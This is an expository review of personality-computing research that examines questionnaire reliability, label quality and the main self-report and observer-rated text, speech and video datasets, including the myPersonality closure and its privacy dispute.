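Questionnaire lengths are safer to take from the instruments' own papers than from surveys of the field. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* lists the BFI-10 with 44 items, which is the length of the original BFI. Rammstedt and John (2007) introduced the BFI-10 in *Measuring personality in one minute or less*, whose subtitle describes it as a 10-item version. The survey names the BFI-10 as the label source for a well-known set of Twitter users, so a reader who trusted the survey would think each trait score was based on eight or more answers, when it was based on two. The survey also lists the EPQ-R, an older questionnaire, with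 48 questions in its text and 100 in its table.

### Length, reliability and breadth

Longer scales are more reliable, but each extra item adds less than the one before. When the IPIP's developers lengthened its scales from 10 to 20 items per trait, alpha rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for extraversion, from 0.82 to 0.88 for agreeableness and from 0.79 to 0.88 for conscientiousness. For extraversion, the average correlation between items fell from 0.40 to 0.34, presumably because the best items were already in the short version.

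| Questionnaire | Items per trait | Internal consistency | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIPI | 2 | 0.40 to 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.77 over six weeks |
| Mini-IPIP | 4 | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.66 for openness and 0.69 for neuroticism over a year (six-trait version) |
| BFI-44 | 8 to 10 | 0.83 to 0.90 | 0.76 to 0.83 over two weeks |
| IPIP, 50 items | 10 | 0.79 to 0.87 | – |
| IPIP, 100 items | 20 | 0.88 to 0.91 (three traits) | – |

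The internal consistency figures are alphas, except for the BFI-44 range, which is for omega, a similar coefficient. The one-year figures come from the Mini-IPIP6, which adds four honesty-humility questions to the Mini-IPIP. The one-year correlation for honesty-humility is 0.71, according to IPIP records.

TIPI's lowest alpha, 0.40 for agreeableness, partly reflects the scale's length. Its two items correlate at about 0.25, and it would take twelve items correlated at that level to reach 0.80. *The Moderating Role of Personality*, a study of meditation, reports an alpha of 0.41 for the same two items in another sample.

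Gosling and colleagues accepted low alphas on purpose. Each TIPI item is a pair of adjectives, and they chose pairs that cover different parts of a trait, such as "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet". In *A Note on Alpha Reliability and Factor Structure in the TIPI*, they explain that they could easily have paired "talkative, verbal" with "untalkative, quiet". Alpha would have been high, but the scale would have measured talkativeness, which is only one part of extraversion. They recommend judging TIPI by test-retest reliability, which is a respectable 0.71 for agreeableness.

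There is good evidence that alpha underestimates TIPI's reliability. If its agreeableness scores really had a reliability of 0.40, they shouldn't correlate above 0.63 with anything, yet among 1,813 students they correlated at 0.70 with agreeableness on the BFI. The average correlation across the five traits was 0.77, the same as the average other researchers had found when comparing two much longer questionnaires with the BFI. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the students answered both questionnaires in one battery of tests and TIPI borrows some of its adjectives from the BFI. In a stricter comparison, 180 of the students completed the NEO-PI-R six weeks later, and their TIPI scores correlated with the matching traits at between 0.56 (openness) and 0.68 (conscientiousness).

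High test-retest reliability, however, doesn't show that a scale covers the whole trait. An extraversion scale that measured only talkativeness could still score very well, because talkative people stay talkative. Correlations with a long questionnaire are better evidence of breadth, so a dataset paper that uses a very short scale should ideally cite both.

Cutting down to one item per trait weakens a questionnaire more. Gosling and colleagues also tried a five-item questionnaire, and had 59 students rate themselves and a stranger they had talked to for 15 minutes. The correlation between self-ratings and strangers' ratings averaged 0.35 when students used the BFI and 0.26 when they used the five items. For agreeableness it fell from 0.24 to 0.02, although the figures for single traits are unreliable with so few students.

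*Twenty Years of Personality Computing* cites work showing that very short scales can substantially increase both missed effects and false ones. Effects are missed because noise hides weak correlations. False effects can arise when researchers use a short scale to control for a trait, because the noisy scores remove only part of the trait's influence and the rest is then attributed to another variable.

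### The video-selfie study

In *How to know who you are through your short video selfies?*, Dong and Xie (2023) gave the Mini-IPIP to 177 users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The alphas were 0.66 for neuroticism, 0.65 for agreeableness, 0.61 for openness, 0.60 for extraversion and 0.34 for conscientiousness. Two psychology students then watched each person's videos and rated them on the same questionnaire. Their average rating correlated significantly with the self-reports only for extraversion, at 0.16.

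The conscientiousness scale's alpha of 0.34 is too low for breadth to explain. Donnellan, Oswald and colleagues (2006), in *The mini-IPIP scales*, used the same four-item design and found alphas at or well above 0.60 in all five of their studies. An alpha of 0.34 implies that the four conscientiousness answers correlated at only about 0.11 on average, while the lowest of the IPIP's published alphas, 0.65, implies about 0.32. Something went wrong in this sample. Translation, hasty answers or an item that wasn't reverse-scored could each explain the low alpha, which isn't enough on its own to distinguish between them.

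Agreement between the two raters on conscientiousness was 0.38. If their impressions had a true correlation of 0.30 with the users' conscientiousness, unreliability in both measures would have reduced it to about 0.11, too small to reach significance with 177 people. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether conscientiousness shows in selfies. Poor measurement can't explain much of the low correlation for agreeableness (0.03), because the alpha for that trait was slightly higher than extraversion's.

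### The dispute over MBTI labels

Critics of the MBTI often say that about half of the people who retake it get a different type. This is compatible with the Myers & Briggs Foundation's test-retest correlations of 0.81 to 0.86, although the two seem to conflict. If scores are normally distributed and the cut is at the median, those correlations mean that each letter stays the same for 80% to 83% of people. A person's type stays the same only if all four letters do, which happens for 41% to 47% of people if the letters change independently.

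Defenders usually reply, correctly, that the people who change letters had only a slight preference to begin with. With a test-retest correlation of 0.85, someone who scores one standard deviation from the cut has about a 95% chance of getting the same letter again, while someone a tenth of a standard deviation away has about a 56% chance. But a four-letter label doesn't record how far each person is from the cut, which is a reason to keep the scores. Defenders also say that the MBTI is meant to help people reflect on their preferences, not to select or diagnose them. That may justify using it in a workshop, but not as a source of training labels, which have to measure personality.

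The best evidence that the MBTI letters measure something comes from *PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020), which collected Reddit users' published test results. Of these users, 393 had both an MBTI type and Big Five scores.

| MBTI letter | Closest Big Five trait | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Extraversion | −0.75 |
| Perceiving | Conscientiousness | −0.58 |
| Thinking | Agreeableness | −0.55 |
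| Intuitive | Openness | 0.43 |

The pattern matches what psychologists found with questionnaires in 1989. The first correlation is high, given that a median split limits it to about 0.80. No MBTI letter corresponds to neuroticism. The nearest is thinking, which has a correlation of −0.34 with it, so MBTI types provide little information for training a model to predict how anxious people are.

I/E is therefore the most usable of the letters as a training label. These correlations don't support treating the types as 16 kinds of people, as a 16-way classifier does.

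Free online tests produce the same four letters as the official MBTI but use different questions. The makers of 16Personalities, one of the most popular, describe their traits as a reworking of the Big Five under MBTI-style letters. A profile label from that site may therefore reflect the Big Five more than the official MBTI. Published Big Five scores also come from a mix of tests. Gjurković and colleagues traced those in their collection to 12 different tests, some reporting raw scores and others percentiles.

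### Self-presentation, careless answers and translation

Social desirability bias is the error that arises when people shade their answers to look good. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* lists three countermeasures: social desirability scales, lie scoring and randomised response. In the first two, which are similar, researchers add statements about virtues that almost nobody has, such as never having disliked anyone, and distrust or adjust the scores of people who claim many of them. Adjusting scores can remove part of the trait the researchers wanted to measure, because unusually kind and conscientious people also endorse such statements.

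Randomised response can't be used to label individuals. In a typical version, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails. Researchers can work out how common a behaviour is in the group, but not whether any one person's answer was true. A simpler precaution is to avoid loaded wording, as Gosling and colleagues did when they picked adjectives for TIPI. Volunteers have less reason to flatter themselves than job applicants do, so a model trained on volunteers' labels may not suit a hiring system whose users hope to compare its output with applicants' questionnaires.

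Careless answers are easier to measure. For *Online panels in social science research*, Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) recruited 474 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 782 through a network of market research panels. Everyone first had to choose synonyms for four words from the BFI, such as "moody". On Mechanical Turk, 94% got all four right, compared with 68% of the panel members. Everyone then completed the 44-item BFI, whether or not they had passed.

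| Trait | Mechanical Turk, passed | Panels, passed | Panels, failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Extraversion | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Neuroticism | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The table gives omega for each group. Although the questionnaire is the same, the drop in omega for extraversion from 0.90 to 0.58 would lower the highest correlation a model could achieve from 0.95 to 0.76. The people who failed weren't necessarily careless, since some may have had limited English, but their labels are just as unreliable either way.

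In a study by Chandler and colleagues, only 24 of the 248 people who failed the synonym test spent a second or less per BFI item, so speed is a poor way to find them. Attention checks did better. These are questions with an obvious right answer, such as whether the person "is not reading the questions in the survey". Among panel members, 55% of those who had failed the synonym test failed at least one of the four checks, compared with 22% of those who had passed it.

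Translation can change a questionnaire even when its name stays the same. TIPI has only two items per trait, so a single badly translated adjective spoils half of a trait's scale. An Italian version that was available on Gosling's website proved inadequate, and Italian researchers had to revise and retest it. *Translation and validation of the Ten-Item Personality Inventory into Spanish and Catalan* reports strong test-retest correlations, so a short questionnaire can still be reliable if its translation is checked. Translations of longer questionnaires also need checking. A Chinese version of the BFI-44 had test-retest correlations of 0.69 to 0.77, slightly below the English figures.

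Even a well-translated questionnaire may measure something that is not a separate trait in the culture where it is used. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* cites researchers who found no support for openness as a separate trait in some Asian cultures, including China and Japan. Their view is contested, but it is a reason to treat openness labels from Douyin users or Japanese speakers more cautiously than extraversion labels.

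### Rewording a questionnaire for observers

Turning a self-report questionnaire into an observer questionnaire takes little more than changing the pronouns. Masumura and colleagues replaced "I am the life of the party" with "he/she is the life of the party" and left the scoring rule unchanged, though one item in the English list still has the original pronoun ("is exacting in my work"). They also told the raters to avoid the middle answer as far as possible, which spreads the scores out but forces raters to guess when they have seen nothing relevant.

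Raters have often seen nothing relevant to the statement. A person who answers "I often feel blue" about themselves can draw on years of memories, whereas the raters of the Japanese videos had about 74 seconds of a stranger talking about, say, a favourite food. Their answers to a statement of the same grammatical form are inferences from the stranger's face, voice and words.

Some researchers ask observers to rate traits directly instead of using questionnaire statements. This is risky because most people understand the trait names less well than psychologists assume. In a pilot study, Gosling and colleagues asked people to rate someone they knew on the single word "conscientious", and the answers correlated at only 0.36 with ratings of the same people on the BFI's conscientiousness scale. Among raters familiar with the Big Five, the correlation was 0.81. For "extraverted", it was 0.76 even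 among ordinary raters. Masumura and colleagues note that the annotators of First Impressions, the large YouTube collection, also rated traits directly. There are therefore no item-level ratings to show how they understood the trait names.

### Training on facets and single items

Two people can get the same trait score in different ways. In the BFI-2, extraversion is the average of sociability, assertiveness and energy level. Someone with facet scores of 4, 2 and 3 gets 3.0, and so does someone with 2, 4 and 3, although the first is more sociable and the second more assertive. They will behave differently on video, but a model given only the trait score has to learn to predict 3.0 for both. Since 2025, researchers have tried giving models the facet scores.

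Masumura and colleagues trained a model on the Japanese videos to predict the five trait scores and all 50 item scores at once, from sound, images and transcripts. Training minimised the sum of the average error on the traits and the average error on the items. On 570 test videos, the mean correlation with the observers' trait scores was 0.677, compared with 0.643 for the same model trained on traits alone. Training with only 10 or 20 of the items gave about 0.65. A variant that predicted the items first and calculated the traits from those predictions reached 0.643, no better than training on traits alone.

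Predictions improved by 0.03 to 0.05 for four traits and got slightly worse for extraversion, which was already the easiest. The test videos come from only 57 people, so a gain of 0.034 could be partly luck. The ratings of five other people correlated with the trait labels at 0.634 and with single items at 0.438. The model reached 0.557 on single items, so it predicts the average opinion of a group of raters more closely than a second small group does, but that doesn't make it a better judge of character than people are.

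A study of self-report labels found a far larger effect. Ansari, Escalera and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Personality Recognition by Comparing the Predictive Power of Traits*, used UDIVA, the collection of filmed two-person conversations and games. They trained separate models on the participants' BFI-2 traits, facets and single items, which they call nuances, and then averaged the facet and item predictions into trait scores so that all three were comparable. These are the results for the conversation task:

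| Training labels | MSE on trait scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant mean) | 0.368 | – |
| 5 traits | 0.174 | 0.71 |
| 15 facets | 0.119 | 0.80 |
| 60 items | 0.049 | 0.95 |

Averaging explains some of the pattern. The item model's MSE on single answers was 0.21, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel when twelve answers make up one trait score. But averaging doesn't explain why the model's error on single answers was 81% lower than that of a constant guess. Gosling and colleagues' one-item scales had an average test-retest correlation of 0.68 over two weeks. If BFI-2 items are about as reliable, even a perfect model could remove only about 68% of the error.

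Other details are hard to explain. The results barely changed between a conversation, a Lego task and two other games, which Ansari and colleagues attribute to the way their method summarises a whole video. Negative emotionality, the BFI-2's name for neuroticism, was the hardest trait to predict from trait or facet labels and the easiest from items. Even the model trained on plain trait scores cut the error by 53%, while the winner of the earlier UDIVA contest cut it by 13%. No participant appeared in both the training and test data, which should rule out the most obvious kind of leak. But in earlier work on digital footprints that Ansari and colleagues cite, items beat traits by a small but consistent margin, and the Japanese result is much closer to that than theirs is. Until another team reproduces the 0.95, it is safer to expect a modest gain.

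Few researchers have access to item-level answers. Masumura and colleagues point out that neither First Impressions nor UDIVA came with public ones, and Ansari's team could use UDIVA's because it includes people who built the dataset. Once a dataset's creators have collected the individual answers, publishing them takes almost no extra work, and it also lets others check the scoring key, recalculate alpha and spot people who gave the same answer to every question.

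## Datasets labelled by the person's own answers

A self-report dataset pairs a person's questionnaire answers with a text or recording by the same person. Errors can enter at every step, from finding that person to releasing the file. Rytting, Novak and colleagues' *RU-ADEPT* (2022) describes these steps in unusual detail for a collection of Russian social media posts.

### From recruitment to a labelled file

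The team recruited native Russian speakers from a survey organisation's pool of respondents. Participants gave informed consent and logged in to VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network, so that a web application could copy their posts. They could add accounts on other sites, such as the blogging platform LiveJournal. They also completed the 60-item BFI-2 and the Short Dark Triad (SD3), a 27-item questionnaire that measures Machiavellianism (a manipulative personality), narcissism and psychopathy. Every page had a link that participants could use to leave the study and have their data marked for deletion.

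In the first round, 28 of 1,005 participants gave the same answer to more than 90% of the statements on one of the questionnaires. In the second round, the software checked for this pattern during the session and let people answer again. Five people repeated the pattern and were excluded.

The team also found that it needed much more text by the participants themselves, so it set a minimum of about 1,200 words, estimated mainly from the number of posts. This gives a model more text to learn from but excludes people who rarely post, who may differ in personality from those who post every day. A model trained on reposts would learn to link one person's label to another person's words. Reposts make up more than half of the 53.7 million tokens (roughly, words) the team collected, and Rytting and colleagues left them out of their analyses.

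Researchers can also make mistakes when matching people to recordings. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a very large video collection from Meta in which, in rare cases, two people shared an identification number or one person had two. If two people share a number, one of them can end up with the other's personality scores. If one person has two numbers, they can appear in both the training and test data even when researchers split the data by participant.

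Researchers score questionnaire answers in different ways. In *SPADE*, Kerz, Qiao and colleagues (2022) collected speeches from online workers who had answered the 44-item BFI. They expressed each trait score relative to the person's own pattern of answers, to correct for a habit of agreeing or disagreeing with everything. The correction is sensible, but the resulting scores centre on zero, so they cannot be combined directly with ordinary averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

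### Essays

The Essays dataset, introduced by the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King in 1999, was the first large collection of texts with personality labels to become a standard test for computer models. *Recognising Personality in Conversation and Text* (Mairesse, Walker and colleagues, 2007) used 2,479 essays by psychology students, with an average length of 766 words. The students had 20 minutes to write down whatever came into their minds, and they completed the Big Five Inventory.

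Computer scientists often use a slightly different version. Kerz and colleagues describe 2,467 essays, averaging 652 words, with a yes-or-no label for each trait. The essays date from 1997 to 2004, so some were written after the 1999 paper. Twelve missing essays can't explain a difference of 114 words in the average, so the two teams probably counted words differently or used differently processed texts. The yes-or-no labels lose more information than the missing essays do.

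*Twenty Years of Personality Computing* lists Essays as not public. However, Fang and colleagues include it among the datasets other researchers can obtain, and Kerz and colleagues call it one of the most widely used public datasets.

All the students had the same instructions and the same amount of time, so differences in task explain less of the variation between essays than between social media posts. But the clues to personality are faint. One of the most introverted students wrote about waiting for internet access and having calculus homework. One of the most extraverted worried about wanting too much from life before mentioning a party. According to *Twenty Years of Personality Computing*, the classifiers that Mairesse and colleagues built in 2007 were less than 62% accurate. With evenly split classes, that corresponds to a correlation below about 0.37.

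### myPersonality

myPersonality, the largest self-report collection, began as a hobby. David Stillwell put a personality questionnaire on Facebook in the summer of 2007, intending to share it with his 50 or so friends there (Stillwell and Kosinski, *myPersonality Project website*, 2015, updated 2018). It spread to friends of friends, and soon thousands of people were taking part every day. Michal Kosinski, then a psychology student at Cambridge, joined the project in 2009. The app closed in 2012 because the two had no time to maintain it.

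Participants' only reward was their scores. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre, where both men worked, argues that this made people answer honestly and carefully. The argument is reasonable because careless answers would have made the scores inaccurate, but wanting a flattering result could also have biased people's answers.

Six million people took a myPersonality questionnaire, and that figure is often given as the dataset's size, but only about 40% of them, or 2.4 million, also agreed to donate data from their Facebook profiles. They had to accept a consent statement and then confirm in a Facebook pop-up window. Outside researchers could apply for anonymised data. Celli, Pianesi and colleagues, in *Workshop on Computational Personality Recognition* (2013), released two datasets so that eight competing teams could test their systems on the same material. One was a public sample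 of the myPersonality data, with posts and friendship-network data from 250 users.

Researchers with access to the full collection produced some of the field's best-known results. Kosinski and co-authors (2013) showed that the pages people "liked" on Facebook revealed a good deal about their personality. Park and co-authors (2015) predicted personality from users' language and examined whether the predictions agreed with questionnaire scores and stayed stable over time. They concluded that such predictions can be valid personality measures.

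Youyou and co-authors (2015) compared personality judgements made by computer models with those made by people's friends. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* reports that the models' judgements correlated at 0.56 with self-reports, and the friends' at 0.49. The comparison favoured the models because they had learned from self-reports, while the friends were giving their own opinions. However, the survey also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Hinds and Joinson in which self-reports correlated more strongly with human judgements (0.38) than with computer predictions (0.30), though the underlying studies differ too much for a close comparison. In a 2024 study by Peters and Matz, also cited in the survey, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the Big Five from Facebook updates with an average correlation of 0.29. This was close to the results of purpose-built systems, although neither model had been specially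 trained for the task.

### How myPersonality closed

In April 2018, Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the myPersonality data. They wrote that vetting projects, answering enquiries and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people. Facebook suspended the myPersonality app the same month, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of misusing Facebook data. Fortune (2018) reported that myPersonality had no direct connection with Cambridge Analytica, although it had inspired the similar app at the centre of the scandal.

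In May, New Scientist reported that a username and password for the myPersonality data had been publicly available on GitHub. Stillwell and Kosinski say that a professor with access had put the login in a file for students, and that they closed the account when they found out. According to the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, the investigation found that the data had been vulnerable for four years and that about 280 people at nearly 150 institutions had registered for access.

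Facebook banned the app on 22 August. Ime Archibong, a Facebook vice president, wrote in *An Update on Our App Investigation* (2018) that myPersonality had failed to agree to an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies "with only limited protections in place". Facebook said it would notify about four million people, well above the founders' figure for data donors. Stillwell replied that users had explicitly and repeatedly given all the necessary consents, that he was willing to give Facebook any information it was entitled to, and that the company had long known about the research. Facebook had invited him to a workshop in 2011 on the academic use of its data.

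The dispute was about what happened to the data after people opted in. Nobody seriously disputed the opt-in itself, and Archibong's own statement describes them as people who "chose to share" their information. *Intimate data from 3 million Facebook users was available online* reports that Facebook told VICE News the app might have broken its rules, and that the concern was the language describing how data would be shared. The founders insist that they never shared data for commercial purposes, while Varsity reports that researchers at commercial institutions had access. Both could be true if those researchers used the data only for non-commercial work.

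The founders' position is weakest on anonymity. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum told New Scientist that the anonymisation would be easy to reverse, because some records combined age, gender and location with the text of status updates. Fang and colleagues point out that, in social media datasets generally, anyone can often find a post's author by pasting the text into a search engine. Participants' consent to donate their data for research did not cover that risk.

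The closure also prevents outsiders from checking the results against the original data. Kerz and colleagues left myPersonality out of their overview of datasets for this reason. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing*, published seven years after sharing ended, still lists it as public.

### PAN 2015 and WASSA

Several later text datasets came from shared tasks, competitions in which every team works with the same data. PAN, a series of competitions on analysing authorship, included personality in 2015. Its dataset contains tweets in English, Spanish, Italian and Dutch by about 300 people (294 in one survey, 300 in another), and researchers can get it on request. The labels come from the BFI-10, a very short questionnaire. An even split would give each language about 74 people, so a team that trains a separate model for each language has very few labels, which are also noisy. PAN's *Author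 Profiling 2015* (2015) also lists Essays and myPersonality as related datasets.

Since 2022, WASSA, a workshop on emotion and opinion in text, has had a shared task in which teams predict people's Big Five scores from English essays those people wrote in reaction to news stories. Fang and colleagues give the size of the 2022 dataset as 2,655, while *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* gives 1,000 people. The larger number probably counts texts, since one person can write several.

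The best average correlation in the WASSA task rose from 0.23 in 2022 to 0.25 in 2023 and 0.30 in 2024, when the baseline system scored 0.13. Language models improved far more over the same years. The essays probably limit the results more than the models do, since a reaction to one sad news story gives little evidence of how organised someone is.

### Speech and video: counting people and hours

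Counting hours makes speech and video collections seem much larger than they are, since 438 hours of interviews with 366 people give only 366 independent labels. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.30 between a model's predictions and the labels, assuming researchers could test the model once on every labelled person.

| Dataset | Labelled people | Hours | Interval around 0.30 |
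|---|---|---|---|
| MuPTA | 30 | 7.5 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| UDIVA v0.5 | 134 | 80 | 0.14 to 0.45 |
| SPADE | 214 | 20 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| AnnoDIFP | 366 | 438 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Seamless Interaction | 2,260 | 4,065, including people without labels | 0.26 to 0.34 |

SPADE has a quarter of UDIVA's hours but gives a slightly more precise result because it has more people. Text datasets can also have a lot of data from few people. In the second round of RU-ADEPT, six people's Blogger pages supplied 11.6 million tokens, more than the VK posts of all 1,292 VK users in the collection.

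**MuPTA** contains recordings of 30 Russian speakers aged 19 to 86, half of them women. According to the Speech and Multimodal Interfaces Laboratory's *Multimodal Personality Traits Assessment (MuPTA) Corpus* page, each person introduced themselves, described two pictures and read sentences aloud while three devices filmed them. The recordings total seven and a half hours, which is about 15 minutes per person, or five minutes if the total counts each device's footage separately. The laboratory used the BFI-2, published in 2017, but cites a 2014 article for the Russian version. That article is too early to be the source of a BFI-2 translation, so it isn't clear which Russian wording the speakers answered. Researchers can request the files by writing to a university email address.

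**UDIVA v0.5** has more people and, more importantly, records many of them more than once. Its 134 participants met in pairs for 145 sessions. Each took part in one to five sessions, with partners they knew or had never met. Ansari and colleagues describe a conversation of about five minutes, a cooperative Lego task, a competitive game and a guessing game about animals. All of a participant's sessions are labelled with the same BFI-2 scores.

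**SPADE** consists of 333 short speeches on climate change, compulsory vaccination or artificial intelligence. Kerz and colleagues paid each participant $5, an hourly rate of about $15. Their reported total of 848,827 transcribed words can't be right, because people would have had to speak at about 700 words a minute. The figure may count characters instead, in which case the average speech has around 500 words, which is normal for three or four minutes. That would make it shorter than the average student essay in the Essays dataset, although Kerz and colleagues say their samples are much longer.

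**AnnoDIFP** is unusual because it uses HEXACO. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *AnnoDIFP Session Audio and Transcripts* (2025) covers in-person interviews with 366 people who had completed the HEXACO-PI-R and the SD3. The interviewer and participant sat in separate soundproofed rooms and communicated by audio and video. After small talk, they went through tasks involving YouTube, a map and a business problem. The release has audio and transcripts for 301 people and only transcripts for the other 65. A commercial speech recognition service produced the transcripts, so models trained on the text are also trained on its errors.

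**Seamless Interaction** is by far the largest of these datasets. Meta and its partners recorded 4,284 people in ten American cities between June 2024 and May 2025, mainly to help AI developers generate realistic gestures and expressions for virtual characters. Participants gave written consent and were paid, and the BFI-2 was optional. The 2,260 people who took it gave consistent answers, with omegas from 0.81 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism.

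A third of the footage is role play, in which one or both people are professional actors. In one scene, one actor is instructed to play a humble citizen and another a confident city councillor. If a shy actor plays the councillor well, the video will show a confident person labelled as shy. Anyone using the collection to study personality should separate these scenes from the ordinary conversations. The public test set for ordinary conversations has 109 people. If about half of them took the BFI-2, a correlation of 0.30 measured on that set would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.52.

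### A lifetime in the label, minutes in the recording

A self-report label can be accurate even when the person's text or recording contains little evidence for it, and a better questionnaire can't fix this. People answer the BFI statement "I see myself as someone who remains calm in tense situations" from years of experience, but a student writing an essay alone for 20 minutes may not face a tense situation, so the essay may show little about how calm they are in one.

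More minutes help, but only up to a point. Suppose researchers measure how much people talk. Let *S* be the variance in people's usual talkativeness, *O* the variance between occasions for the same person, and *M* the variance from one minute to the next. If the variations are independent and researchers record *n* minutes in total, spread evenly over *j* occasions, the average they measure correlates with people's usual talkativeness at

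√(*S* / (*S* + *O*/*j* + *M*/*n*))

With illustrative values of 1 for *S*, 2 for *O* and 6 for *M*, one minute of recording gives a correlation of 0.33 and an hour gives 0.57. Even an endless recording of a single occasion would give at most 0.58, because it wouldn't show how the person behaves on another day or in other company. Four 15-minute recordings on different occasions would give 0.79. Researchers with a fixed number of recording hours would therefore learn more by filming the same people on several days, as in UDIVA for some participants, or by filming more people, than by making each session longer.

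The occasion also affects how traits relate to word use. Mehl, Robbins and Holleran (2012), in *How Taking a Word for a Word Can Be Problematic*, compared essays by 90 people with recorded snippets of the same people's daily conversations, and found that the links between traits and word use differed strongly between the two. A word that indicates extraversion in conversation may therefore indicate nothing in an essay, and a model trained on the Essays dataset may not work on phone calls.

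Mairesse and colleagues note that correlations between word categories and traits were considerably larger in everyday speech than in the student essays. This fits the idea that people reveal more about their personality in daily life than in a writing exercise, but the speech came from only 96 people, and chance correlations are larger in small samples. Unrelated measures would typically show correlations of about 0.08 with 96 people and 0.02 with nearly 2,500.

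### Who volunteers

Self-report datasets contain only people who agreed to take part. In Seamless Interaction, Agrawal and colleagues compared their participants' BFI-2 scores with those of 3,071 people in representative samples of American adults. The participants covered the whole range of every trait, but high extraversion and openness were more common among them than in the general population.

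The comparison can't separate the effects of volunteering to be filmed, acting for a living and choosing to answer a 60-question personality questionnaire. Outgoing, curious people are plausibly more willing to talk to a stranger on camera. The collection also includes many professional actors, who may well be more extraverted and open than average, and almost half of the participants skipped the questionnaire.

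A model trained on such a group has fewer introverts to learn from, and it may overestimate the extraversion of people who would never have volunteered. Selection can also create false links between traits. Suppose half of all people are outgoing, half are curious, the two traits are unrelated, and everyone with at least one of them volunteers. Among the volunteers, every quiet person is curious, but only half of the outgoing people are. A model could learn to treat quietness as a sign of curiosity, although the two are unrelated in the general population.

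Other recruitment methods select different people. Essays contains only psychology students, myPersonality attracted people who wanted to know their scores, and RU-ADEPT used people who had already signed up for surveys. AnnoDIFP's procedure allows a partial check for selection effects. People completed questionnaires online before the researchers invited some of them to the laboratory, so the researchers could compare the scores of those who came with the scores of those who didn't. The comparison would still leave out people who ignored the first questionnaire.

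### The datasets compared

| Dataset | Labelled people | Material per person | Language | Questionnaire | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | About 2,470 | One essay, about 650 to 770 words | English | BFI | Public, usually with yes-or-no labels |
| myPersonality | 6 million, of whom 2.4 million donated Facebook data | Posts, likes and profile details; amount varies | Several | Several, mainly Big Five | Closed in 2018 |
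| PAN 2015 | About 300 | Tweets | English, Spanish, Italian, Dutch | BFI-10 | On request |
| WASSA 2022 | About 1,000 (2,655 texts) | Essays reacting to news stories | English | Big Five questionnaire | Public |
| RU-ADEPT | 1,311 | Social media posts; amount varies widely | Russian | BFI-2, SD3 | Public, anonymised, without tweets |
| SPADE | 214 | One or two speeches of a few minutes | English | BFI-44 | On request |
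| UDIVA v0.5 | 134 | One to five filmed sessions, about half an hour each | Spanish, Catalan, English | BFI-2 | For researchers, without item answers |
| MuPTA | 30 | At most about 15 minutes of video | Russian | BFI-2 | On request, research only |
| AnnoDIFP | 366 | Interview of over an hour on average | English | HEXACO-PI-R, SD3 | Linguistic Data Consortium |
| Seamless Interaction | 2,260 of 4,284 | One or more filmed sessions of an hour | English | BFI-2 | Public, except for a private test set |

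## Datasets labelled by observers

Observers label a recording using only the recording itself, which is also the only input to a model trained on their labels. This avoids a weakness of self-report labels, which pair a few minutes of video with a score based on years of experience. But observers' labels describe apparent personality, the impression a clip makes on strangers, and they reflect any stereotypes those strangers share.

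Researchers collect observer labels in two ways. In rating, several people fill in a questionnaire about a stranger, and the researchers average their scores. In pairwise comparison, people watch two clips and choose the person who shows more of a trait, and a statistical model turns many of these choices into scores.

| Dataset | Clips | People | Clip length | Observers | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
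| SSPNet Speaker Personality Corpus | 640 | 322 | 10 seconds, sound only | 11, each judging every clip | BFI-10 |
| YouTube vlogs | 404 | 404 | 1 minute | 5 online workers per clip | TIPI |
| Japanese self-introductions | 10,100 | 1,010 | 74 seconds on average | 5 per clip (10 in the test set), from a pool of 200 | 50-item Big Five questionnaire, HEXACO-60 |
| ChaLearn First Impressions | 10,000 | Over 2,700 | 15 seconds | About 2,500 online workers, one per pair of clips | One adjective pair per trait |
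| RecruitView | 2,011 | Over 300 | About 30 seconds | Clinical psychologists | Comparisons on 12 qualities |

### Rating strangers with a questionnaire

The SSPNet Speaker Personality Corpus consists of 640 clips from French-language Swiss radio news, broadcast in February 2005. Eleven judges listened to every clip and filled in the BFI-10 questionnaire after each one. Because the same people judged every speaker, a judge who consistently gives low scores lowers all the speakers' scores and doesn't change their ranking. In *Automatic Personality Perception*, Mohammadi and Vinciarelli used the corpus to predict the judges' ratings from the sound of the speaker's voice.

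*The Voice of Personality*, by Mohammadi, Vinciarelli and Mortillaro, reports that the judges did not know French, so they reacted to how people spoke and not to what they said. The corpus is therefore well suited to studying voices but a poor choice for models that also use transcripts, because the words played no part in the labels. *Assessment of Personality Dimensions Across Situations Using Conversational Speech* (2025) adds that the judges heard each speaker in only one situation. A newsreader may therefore be rated as organised only because they have a good broadcasting voice.

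The YouTube vlog corpus covers 194 men and 210 women who talk to a camera. According to the *Youtube-Personality* page of Idiap, a Swiss research institute, workers on Mechanical Turk watched one minute of each video and rated the speaker with TIPI, the ten-item questionnaire. A company transcribed the full videos, which total about 28 hours, or roughly four minutes per person. Models trained on the transcripts therefore use about three minutes of speech per person that the raters never heard. Idiap no longer offers the corpus for download.

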